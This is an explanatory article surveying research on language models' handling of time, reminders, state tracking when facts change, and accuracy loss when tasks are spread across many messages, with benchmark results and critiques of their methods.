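Keeping a separate list of unfinished intentions seems to work better than frequent reminders. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a system that records each goal, any condition for acting on it, and whether the goal is a one-off. When something new happens, a model decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. The system removes a one-off goal once the agent has acted on it. On PM-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 76%. The best of six other memory methods reached 73%, so other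 designs can achieve much of the gain.

### When nobody asks for a reminder

Users often mention a fact that will matter later without asking the model to do anything about it. TriggerBench, the test with the cello in the taxi, has 1,265 tasks of this kind, built from 488 scenarios. To find out whether failures come from forgetting, Zhang and colleagues also asked direct questions about the same conversations, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But it gave the necessary reminder unprompted in over 90% of cases in the shortest conversations and under 40% in the longest. The model could still find the fact, but often failed to connect it with what the user had just written.

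Asking for a reminder in advance helps a lot. In scenarios about times and deadlines, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 59% of cases when the user had only mentioned the relevant fact, and in 81% when the user had asked for a heads-up. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, the rates fell to 26% and 58%. A second request in the user's last message could distract the model, cutting the 81% to 51% in the shorter conversations.

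Newer models do better over long conversations. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the ordinary cases at 40,000 tokens, compared with 98% in shorter conversations. But difficult work before a reminder is due can still make a model miss it. When a large Qwen3 model had to solve a competition maths problem first, it gave the reminder about 76% of the time after short solutions and about 40% after the longest.

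PM-Bench and TriggerBench always run the model at the moment when it should act, PM-Bench through the next step of the simulation and TriggerBench through the user's next message. A turn-based model that is due to send a reminder at nine o'clock won't run at that time if the user stays silent, so it can't send the reminder however well it retains the instruction.

### When the clock runs while the model thinks

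In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Messages arrive and the clock advances while the model is still working out its next step. In one timed task, the agent has to message the colleagues the user is meeting that day and ask who should order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order it. An action counts only if the agent takes it within a set time window.

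No model completed more than 8.5% of the timed tasks. That score belonged to Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning on. GPT-5 had the best overall result on Gaia2, but it did worse on timed tasks the more it reasoned:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Tasks requiring a series of actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers then repeated the timed tasks without counting the time models took to generate text. GPT-5's score on the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks but was too slow to complete any of them. The remaining failures had other causes. For instance, some tasks require simultaneous actions within a narrow window, but the test software allowed only one tool call at a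 time.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The conflict between speed and careful reasoning is likely to last longer. High reasoning made GPT-5.2 better at noticing that a reminder was due in TriggerBench, which had no time limit. Froger and colleagues suggest processing routine steps quickly and reasoning longer only where a task needs it.

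### Models that keep listening

Some newer voice models are full-duplex, which means they can listen and speak at the same time instead of taking turns, and they keep running through silences. According to *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (2025), many such systems repeatedly predict a "silence token" while the user talks.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* explains how this can give a model access to elapsed time. The company's system, announced in May 2026, alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. Silence stays in the context along with everything else. If $n$ is the number of these short exchanges since Husk said he was leaving, then

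$$T_{wall} = n \times 0.2 \text{ seconds}.$$

Five seconds of silence is 25 exchanges and a ten-minute run is 3,000, so the two no longer look the same to the model. It may not be able to tell 3,000 exchanges from 2,500, though, because the design supplies the information but doesn't guarantee an accurate count.

Thinking Machines gives "How long did it take me to run one mile?" as an example of a question that turn-based models cannot answer accurately. Its TimeSpeak test measures whether a model can speak at times the user has set, such as reminding the user to breathe in and out every four seconds. A reply counts only if it has the right content and comes at the right moment. This is close to what Husk's video calls for, but TimeSpeak is the company's internal test of an ability it designed its own model to have.

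OpenAI released its own full-duplex model, GPT-Live-1, on 8 July 2026. The model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or call a tool, and OpenAI says this gives it "a better sense of time". The announcement includes evaluations of conversational flow, science questions, web search and telephone support, but not timing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk tried the model straight away. He asked how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. That error doesn't show whether the model can time a run.

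ChatGPT's voice mode has since moved to GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI says on its help page that the software uses the device's time zone to interpret words like "today", and advises users to check time-sensitive answers. A time zone helps the software work out the date but not how long a run lasted, so this doesn't settle whether the current version can do what Husk asked.

Public tests of full-duplex models mostly measure how well they handle conversation. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Live-1 scores 97.3% for conversational dynamics, and the leading model, StepAudio 3 Realtime, scores 98.9%. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test of 14 models, with 4,691 examples of situations such as waiting, taking a turn and interrupting. It also checked whether each model's later behaviour fitted what it had just done, and found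 this to be a weakness. A model can pass the waiting part of such a test without being asked how long the pause lasted.

Continuous listening suits intervals of seconds or minutes. Sound and video fill the context quickly, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions remain difficult. It would be wasteful to keep a model listening from Monday to Friday just to deliver one reminder.

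### Clocks and schedulers

Ordinary software already solves the problem in Husk's video. A tool can record the time when he leaves and again when he returns, and a program can subtract one from the other. The model only has to call the tool twice and read out the result, but some models rarely check a clock even when they have one.

A scheduler does the same for future times. The model turns "remind me at nine" into an entry with a time and an instruction, then can stop computing. At nine o'clock, the scheduler either sends the reminder itself or starts the model with the stored instruction. *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning* (Schwartz, 2026) describes such a feature in ChatGPT, called Scheduled Tasks. With a scheduler, a model wouldn't need to keep checking the clock for the asthma medication in PM-Bench. A program can also detect many events without the model's judgment. For example,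 it can watch an inbox and start the model when an email arrives.

The model is still needed when the user's words need interpretation. A program can detect a new email from the boss, but someone or something has to decide whether "looks good, just fix page four" counts as approval of the slides. A scheduler also can't remind the user about a cello if the user never asked for a reminder.

An entry can also go out of date before its time comes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between requests, points out that an action a user authorised last week may no longer be permitted today, and that benchmarks rarely test whether an agent can tell the difference. If Ana had asked on Monday for an automatic taxi booking at 6:30 on Friday, and the model had not changed the entry when she mentioned 8:30, the scheduler would still have placed the booking at 6:30, two hours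 too early for her new reservation.

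## Does a model keep up when facts change during the conversation?

An error like the outdated taxi booking can also occur without a scheduler, in an ordinary reply, whenever a later message changes what an earlier one established. Researchers call the ability to avoid this error state tracking, which means keeping track of the current value of each fact as events change it. It differs from recall, which only requires finding a fact somewhere in the text.

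Ana's babysitter shows the difference. The conversation contains 6:15, 7:00 and 8:30, but the right answer, 7:45, isn't in any message. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, define state tracking as computing the final state that results when a series of changes acts on a starting state:

$$q_T = m_T(\dots m_2(m_1(q_0)))$$

Here $q_0$ is Monday's plan for the dinner, the taxi and the babysitter. The only change, $m_1$, moves all three an hour and a half later. If there were more changes, missing one could make everything after it wrong. But the state stays the same size however long the conversation gets, so a person could keep track of it with three lines on a notepad.

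Ana at least mentioned the dinner when she reported the change. Users often report something new without mentioning the older fact that it affects.

### Changes that the user only implies

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. If the user then asks for a commute plan for the week, a good answer leaves out the bike, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling.

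Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. Let $v_o(a)$ be what an old message shows about some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they get to work. A new message $m_n$ conflicts with it if, given common knowledge $K$, it implies that the old value no longer holds:

$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

The conflict is implicit if the user never states this outright, for instance by writing "I no longer cycle".

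The researchers built 400 such cases. In half, the old and new messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a broken leg rules out cycling.

Some of the spreading changes require guesswork. In one example, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a scorpion indoors and into a boot. The user has probably moved to a desert, but could be on holiday there. When the question is direct, the scoring allows for this by passing a model that recognises the old fact may no longer be true.

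Language models wrote the old and new messages, and at least one member of the research team reviewed each case. The researchers then put each pair into a history of 50 chat sessions, with about 593 turns and 150,000 tokens. They removed other chats that could affect the fact in question, and they dated the final question so that the new fact would still apply. (A commute plan for a year later could reasonably include the bike.)

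Each case has three questions, for a total of 1,200. In the cycling case they go roughly like this:

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises that the old fact is out of date | Does the user still cycle to the office? |
| Whether it accepts a false premise | Since the user loves cycling to work, can you suggest a new scenic route? |
| Whether it acts on the new fact | I have to be at the office tomorrow. What's the best way to get there? |

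The models read the history directly and answered each question in a separate request, so one question couldn't give away the answer to another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

| Model | Kind of change | Old fact out of date | False premise | Acts on new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same attribute | 92 | 30 | 71 | 55.2 |
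| | Spreading | 69 | 14 | 55 | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same attribute | 76 | 4 | 39 | 31.3 |
| | Spreading | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Same attribute | 41 | 1.5 | 42 | 22.4 |
| | Spreading | 25 | 1.5 | 23.5 | |
| GPT-5.4 | Same attribute | 35 | 2 | 29 | 15.7 |
| | Spreading | 9 | 2 | 17 | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher than the other three models but still got only a little over half of the questions right. All four models did worse on spreading changes, except where their scores were already close to zero.

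Models did worst on questions with false premises. For changes to the same attribute, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated fact in 92% of cases when asked about it directly, but in only 30% when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. The history was the same both times, so the model had the new fact and could usually use it. The chatbots that accepted false details in questions about the day's news made a similar mistake.

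Accepting the premise is partly excusable, because the question is the most recent text in the context, and a user who mentions their daily ride some time after breaking a leg may have recovered. But the models rarely acknowledged the new fact, even though the scoring is generous here too. A reply passes if it does so, which means a model could suggest a route, add "if your leg has healed", and probably get credit.

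### How reliable are STALE's scores?

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged all the replies. To check its judgments, Chao and colleagues scored 240 replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 by hand and agreed with 95.8% of its verdicts. It failed eight replies that they had passed and passed two that they had failed.

Seven of those eight replies were to the question that tests whether the model acts on the new fact. People had passed 42 replies to that question, so the judge wrongly failed one in six of them. If that error rate held throughout the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's real scores for acting on the new fact would be about 85% for same-attribute changes and 66% for spreading changes, close to its scores of 92% and 69% when asked directly.

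The researchers conclude that models often recognise a change without acting on it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, much of that gap could come from an overly strict judge, although 42 replies is a small sample to base a correction on. The gap looks more likely to be real for Qwen3.5-27B, because correcting for the judge would raise its score only from 39% to about 47%, compared with 76% on the direct question. The false-premise results would hardly change, as the judge failed only one of the 14 replies that people had passed.

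The artificial histories are harder to correct for. Each contains one planted change, and the other chats come from an older benchmark, not from the same imagined person. A real user with a broken leg would probably mention it more than once, making it easier for a model to take into account. But real circumstances can also change several times, or so gradually that no single message marks the change. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover those cases.

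### Changes that the user states openly

Models do much better when a user openly corrects a fact. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed corrections, requests to forget something and other updates in chat histories of about 61,000 tokens. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the histories directly and correctly answered 73% to 85% of the questions about corrected facts.

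The models gave an outdated value in only 2% to 4% of the cases researchers checked for this, so most of their mistakes seem to have had other causes, such as missing a detail or confusing two similar things. When given only the relevant chats, the models answered 78% to 93% of the questions about corrections correctly. Most did worse in the long histories when they had to follow several changes in sequence, with scores from 65% to 83%. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Hao and colleagues note that its judgments were somewhat unstable, so small differences between the models mean little.

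An openly stated change can still cause errors if the model has to work out what follows from it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced StateMemBench to test this. In one conversation, a shopper orders ten snack packs a week and remarks that two weeks' worth is 20. Later the shopper reduces the weekly amount to seven. At the end, the shopper places the two-week order for a school trip and asks how many packs that makes.

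The right answer is 14. A model that repeats the old total will answer 20, and a model that makes some other mistake might answer 17. The researchers can tell these errors apart because of how they build each scenario:

1. They write the events as a small program, with steps such as setting the weekly amount to ten and later to seven.
2. They run the whole program to get the correct answer.
3. They apply simple shortcuts to the same events, such as repeating a total without recalculating it or choosing the option mentioned most often.
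4. If a shortcut gives a different answer from the full program, they record that answer as the one a model would give if it failed to track the state.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the events into a natural conversation, and software checks that the important facts are there.

The model being tested replies in its own words, without seeing the list of possible answers. Another model then matches the reply to the list.

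StateMemBench has 234 scenarios and 322 questions. Most of the conversations have about 165 turns and only 3,000 tokens, and the longer ones have about 600 turns and up to 15,000 tokens. Both fit easily in a current model's context window. The dependencies are also in the text, so the model doesn't have to guess that a change in the weekly amount affects the two-week total.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three models that read the whole conversation.

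| What makes the question difficult | GPT-5.4 Nano | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user had made a firm commitment based on an old value | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| An earlier result needs recalculating | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| The conversation mentions a wrong option more often | 57 | 6 | 10 |
| Several of these at once | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| Control: the earlier answer is still right | 62 | 64 | 69 |
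| All questions | 27.7 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

A question about a bonus illustrates the first row. A user sets a rule that a bonus over $6,200 goes into a retirement account and one under $1,900 stays in the current account. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user firmly commits to paying it into the retirement account. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks whether to do the same as last time. Under the rule, this bonus stays in the current account, but the model has to apply the rule to the new amount instead of repeating the earlier decision.

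The control questions penalise a model for changing an answer that should stay the same. Without them, a model could do well by always using the latest value it had seen.

GPT-5.4 Nano had the best overall score, 27.7%. Most errors were the ones the researchers had predicted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the predicted wrong answer to 64% of all questions, and Qwen3.5-9B did so for 65.5%.

### Why StateMemBench's scores are so low

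The researchers selected hard questions, so the low scores don't mean that models get three out of four ordinary questions wrong. Apart from the control questions, they kept a scenario only if Claude Haiku 4.5, which is similar to the other models tested, gave the predicted wrong answer in at least three of five attempts when reading the full conversation. They also required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer correctly at least two thirds of the time when it had only the relevant sessions, so it's unlikely that many of the questions are unanswerable.

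The researchers also tested only small and medium-sized models, with reasoning switched off. The snack-pack question takes only one multiplication, but the model first has to find the latest weekly amount and recognise that the old total depends on an earlier amount. Reasoning through these steps before answering could make a big difference.

Having to answer immediately seems to explain a large part of the low score. In another experiment in the paper, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the conversation and some retrieved notes for a sample of 60 questions, and had to summarise the relevant information before answering. It got 43% to 57% right, depending on where the notes came from. The sample contained more of the easier control questions than the full test did, but at the accuracy rates in the table, the model would still have got only about 20% of the sample right.

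The benchmark is better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail. Within its limits, it shows that a model can repeat an outdated answer even when its context contains the whole of a short conversation in which every change is stated.

### Failures with all the evidence supplied

Fan and colleagues also looked for this problem in LongMemEval (2025), an existing test that wasn't selected to bring it out. The test consists of questions about a user's past chats. In the version they used, the prompt contains every fact needed for the answer, so a failed search can't cause mistakes.

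DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 270 of 306 questions right. The researchers then had two models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o, sort the 36 failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stale or incomplete state | 16 |
| Answering when the information wasn't available | 10 |
| Answer in the wrong form | 9 |
| Faulty reasoning from the current facts | 1 |

Stale or incomplete state was thus the most common cause, at 44% of failures, but it affected only about 5% of all the questions.

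DeepSeek-V4 attributed 23 of the failures to stale or incomplete state and GPT-4o attributed 20, and the figure of 16 counts only those where both did. In a separate check, two people reviewed 12 failures from this and another benchmark, including six on which the model judges had disagreed. The judge had attributed six of the 12 to stale or incomplete state, while one person chose that label for one case and the other for three. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the judges' rates as upper limits.

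The label also covers more than outdated facts. Ten of the 16 cases were questions that required combining information from several chats. Only two were questions about an updated fact, and the model got eight such questions wrong in total.

In one of the ten, a user has a 5-gallon fish tank and sets up a 20-gallon one, which they name Amazonia and discuss at length. They also briefly mention a 1-gallon tank that they set up for a friend's child. Later they ask how many tanks they have, including the one for the child. The correct answer is three, but the model answered two. It left out the child's tank, even though the question referred to it. The error didn't come from using an old value, because none of the tanks had gone.

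The researchers also tested whether reasoning prevents such errors. On 50 LongMemEval questions that drew on several chats, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 84% right with reasoning off and 76% with it on. Reasoning corrected three answers but introduced seven errors, including the one about the fish tanks. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the large improvement that summarising first produced in StateMemBench. The results may differ because the model could already answer most of these questions, which left little room for improvement, or because the instruction to summarise directed its attention to the right facts.

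### Newer models and longer chains of changes

STALE and StateMemBench didn't test models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. In a later study, *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the half of STALE in which a change to one attribute affects another. They rewrote those cases so that an agent leaves a team and returns after the situation has changed. In their Static baseline, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5-122B 28% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on STALE's original questions, but the formats are too different to conclude that Gemini 3 Flash is better at this. Both studies found large differences between models.

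Yen and colleagues tested more recent models on a different kind of state tracking. The models given inputs of 512,000 tokens included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models did almost perfectly on tasks that involved finding a fact. But they often did no better than a simple strategy such as guessing on three other tasks, which were following balls under cups as the cups changed places, counting coins as people moved them between piles, and keeping a record of orders in a market.

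This is good evidence that strong recall doesn't guarantee state tracking, but it doesn't show how often a leading model would miss Ana's new dinner time. A game with thousands of swaps gives a model far more chances to make a mistake than a plan that changes once. The models were also told not to use code, which would have made the cup game trivial. That restriction makes more sense if the game is treated as a test of conversation, where a change may come in a casual remark that a simple program would miss.

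In tests of open models with shorter inputs, raising the output limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens to allow more reasoning sometimes improved the results, but raising it to 32,000 helped little further. Some models tried to write out every step. One Qwen3.5 model worked through the cup swaps one at a time and reached the output limit at swap 817 without giving an answer.

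## Why do answers get worse when a task is spread over many messages?

A model can also go wrong in a long conversation even when no fact has changed. People often start with a vague request and add details as they go, and the model may answer before it has them all. Its early answer then stays in the conversation, alongside the later details that show it to be wrong.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how spreading a task over many messages affects answers in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models can do well from one complete message and gave the models the details a piece at a time. Real users do something similar. In an experiment the researchers cite, people who had a complete question in front of them passed on every detail only 34% of the time.

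The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The award committee discussed concerns about the age of the models but considered the conclusions still relevant to the best current models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

### A maths problem in five messages

In one of the original tasks, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into pieces like these:

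1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the obvious answer is three hours. Only in the fifth does the user mention that the snowballs were melting all along, which makes the answer five hours. This failure differs from missing a change of plan. When Ana's dinner moved to 8:30, the old time had been correct on Monday and she had written it herself, whereas the three-hour answer came from the model and was never correct.

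To run thousands of these conversations, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. If the model being tested asked how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user could reply with the third piece. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers did not tell that model in advance that the details would arrive gradually.

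Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that this scoring favours the split conversations, because the model can try several times and needs to be right only once.

The researchers also included a control in which the model got all the pieces as a list in a single message. If splitting a task lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would fall in this control too.

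### Results from 15 models

The experiment covered 600 instructions across six kinds of task, and each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition. These are the average scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
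| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

All 15 models did worse on every task when they got it one piece per message. On average they lost 39% of their original score, as in a fall from 90 to 55. Stronger models had little advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35.5%, and a Llama 3.1 model with only eight billion parameters lost 37.5%.

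The models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the task into pieces did little harm by itself. Length is also an unlikely explanation. It can hurt performance, but every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most needed fewer than 8,000.

The loss depends on whether a new piece of the task changes the whole answer. The researchers also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document, given to them two sentences per message. Neither model did noticeably worse than when it got the whole document at once, because a new sentence rarely affects the translation of the earlier ones.

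### Best-case ability and variation between runs

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some tasks at all, or that it now succeeds only some of the time. To tell these apart, the researchers calculated two measures from each instruction's ten scores, $S$:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

$P_{90}$, the 90th percentile, is roughly the second-best of the ten scores, and $P_{10}$ is roughly the second-worst. $A$, which the researchers call aptitude, measures best-case ability. $U$, which they call unreliability, measures how much the result varies between runs.

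The paper illustrates this with an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks, ten times each:

| Condition | Results | Average | Best case | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Nine tasks always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split, first possibility | Six tasks always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split, second possibility | Nine tasks right in six or seven runs, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

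The decline came more from inconsistency than from lost ability. Best-case ability fell by an average of 16%, while variation rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best-case score fell from 83 to 71, but its worst-case score fell from 70 to 20. Stronger models were more consistent than weaker ones when they got the full instructions at once, but all the models varied by similar amounts when the instructions were split over many messages.

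The small drop in best-case ability is less reassuring than it sounds. When answers are marked either right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has the same best-case score as one that succeeds in all ten. The measure shows the models could still sometimes find the answer, but someone who asks only once can't count on getting the best run.

Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. With full instructions, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's variation from 17.8 points to 2.8. In split conversations, variation fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and it was still about 30 when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains even at zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of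 the conversation.

Splitting a task across just two messages made GPT-4o's results much less consistent. The researchers divided each of 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's scores varied by 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. These instructions were more complex than most in the study, so a single follow-up message might affect a simpler request less.

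### Why early answers do lasting damage

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the decline in answer quality to models answering too soon and then relying on those early answers. In one conversation, a user wanted the total calories in some baked goods. The small Llama 3.1 model began by describing four irrelevant pastries. It kept updating its assumptions as the real details arrived, but ended up giving the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone.

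On the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a correct answer ended the conversation, so a model that was right first time could count as having waited until the end. But this wouldn't explain why scores also rose steadily across the first four fifths, from 30.9 to 60.4. More seriously, the researchers didn't control when the models answered, and some tasks that invite early guesses may also be harder to get right.

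Another experiment provides better evidence. The simulated user repeated earlier details, either in every message or all together at the end. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks, next to scores from the control, in which the model got all the pieces at the start.

| Model | No repetition | Earlier pieces repeated in every message | All pieces repeated at the end | All pieces in one message at the start |
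|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

In the last two columns, the model has all the details in a single message, with slightly different wording. The main difference is that when the user repeats the details at the end, the earlier conversation, including the model's wrong answers, is still in the context window. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower in that case than with a clean start, even though the final message said those answers were wrong. The old conversation therefore seems to lower scores even when the model has all the information it needs.

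The answers also show signs of earlier guesses. Correct programs were 27% longer on average when the instructions were split across messages than when they were given all at once, which suggests that the models kept adding to earlier attempts instead of starting again. In five of the six tasks, conversations with shorter replies had better results, perhaps because short replies contain fewer assumptions.

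Reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their scores. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, which may have given them more assumptions to build on.

### Have newer models improved?

Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the average loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was largest in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

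The improvement may be even smaller than those averages suggest. The 39% drop was measured against performance with the original instructions, while the new one, according to The Decoder, was measured against performance with all the pieces in one message. By the second measure, the older models lost about 36%.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in one newer model, GPT-5.2, whose average score on four of the tasks fell by 47%. Its Python score fell from 83.2 to 39.4. DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning on, lost a fifth of its Python score but more than half of its scores on database queries and commands for other software. The researchers put the pieces in a logical order, so a jumbled conversation can't explain the losses.

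### Is the model at fault, or the conversation?

Liu and colleagues accept that models answer too soon, but argue that this is reasonable because developers train models to be helpful, and most people would rather have a provisional answer than a series of questions. The trouble comes when the model makes a wrong assumption and the user doesn't object. A real person might have corrected the mistake, but the simulated user just supplies the next detail, and the model treats this as approval of what it has written so far.

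The researchers separate working out what the user wants from doing it:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

$C$ is the conversation, $R$ is a reply and $I$ is a request that the user might have in mind. $P(I \mid C)$ is the chance that the model settles on that request, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the chance that it then gives that reply. Suppose a model settles on the right request 60% of the time and, when it does, answers correctly 95% of the time. If settling on the wrong request always leads to a wrong answer, the model will be right only 57% of the time.

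To fix the first part, they put a second model between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant sees only that request. The second model follows written rules, which another model produced by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. One rule was to take numbers and other details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's speculative examples.

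| Model | Full instructions | One piece per message | With a rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Rewriting recovered about 60% of the loss for all three models and made their results more consistent. But the rules came from examples in the same benchmark, with five instructions for each kind of task. The researchers also acknowledge that the simulated user behaves in much the same way throughout, so the rules may work less well for real people, who express themselves in different ways.

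The two papers largely agree that the model goes wrong by filling a gap with a guess and then treating the guess as part of the request. The results of rewriting also fit Laban and colleagues' explanation, because rewriting removes the assistant's old answers from its context.

They disagree about whether better models could solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't fix it alone, because the conversation lacks the information to determine what the user wants. That may be true halfway through, when Jay's user hasn't yet mentioned melting. But by the end, the simulated user has revealed every piece, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts it needs.

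Their own remedy also counts against the claim. The second model is also a language model, and with a few rules it can often work out the full request from the same conversation. There is no obvious reason why developers couldn't train an assistant to do this itself. The similar losses across models of different sizes show only that making models larger hasn't been enough so far.

### Starting again, and other remedies

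Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong. Users can first ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new chat. In the control that supports this advice, models kept 95% of their original score, but they worked from a complete and accurate list of details. A model's own summary may leave something out or include one of its guesses.

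The quality of the summary seems to matter a lot. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ordinary summaries raised GPT-4o-mini's average score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and the memory system Mem0 raised it to 56.5, while the rewritten requests raised it to 73.9. A user who starts again should therefore check that the summary contains only what they asked for.

A warning is easier to add but helps much less. Laban and colleagues told models in the system prompt that the conversation would probably be spread over several turns and lack details at first, and scores improved by about 1%.

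Developers could also train models to wait or ask for missing details. Laban and colleagues cite research finding that people are 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Ming Li that uses reinforcement learning to reduce the drop in performance when a task is split over many messages, rewarding models for accuracy and for abstaining. They consider such training effective in controlled settings, but object that users generally expect an immediate answer. A model could meet that expectation with a provisional answer that states its assumptions, then solve the problem afresh when more details arrive.

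### When the user changes the subject

Repeating all the user's messages helps only if they still belong to the same task. If Ana finishes planning her dinner and asks for a recipe for Saturday, the half-hour taxi ride is irrelevant. The model has to distinguish messages that add to the current request from those that start a new one.

*Beyond Continuity*, a study presented at ICLR 2026, tested whether ten models could detect a change of topic and choose which earlier messages were still relevant. Only some reasoning models and models with strong instructions detected topic changes accurately. Open models often carried over old context even when the user clearly signalled the change. Where information appeared in the conversation biased all ten models. The conversations were synthetic, though based on real datasets.

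*MultiChallenge*, by Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, is a broader test of four skills that long conversations require: following earlier instructions, using details the user mentioned earlier, staying consistent with previous replies, and revising work through several versions. Gupta and Siegel (2026) published new results in March in *MultiChallenge Update*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 65.67%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 63.41%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.97%. All of these models have since had successors.

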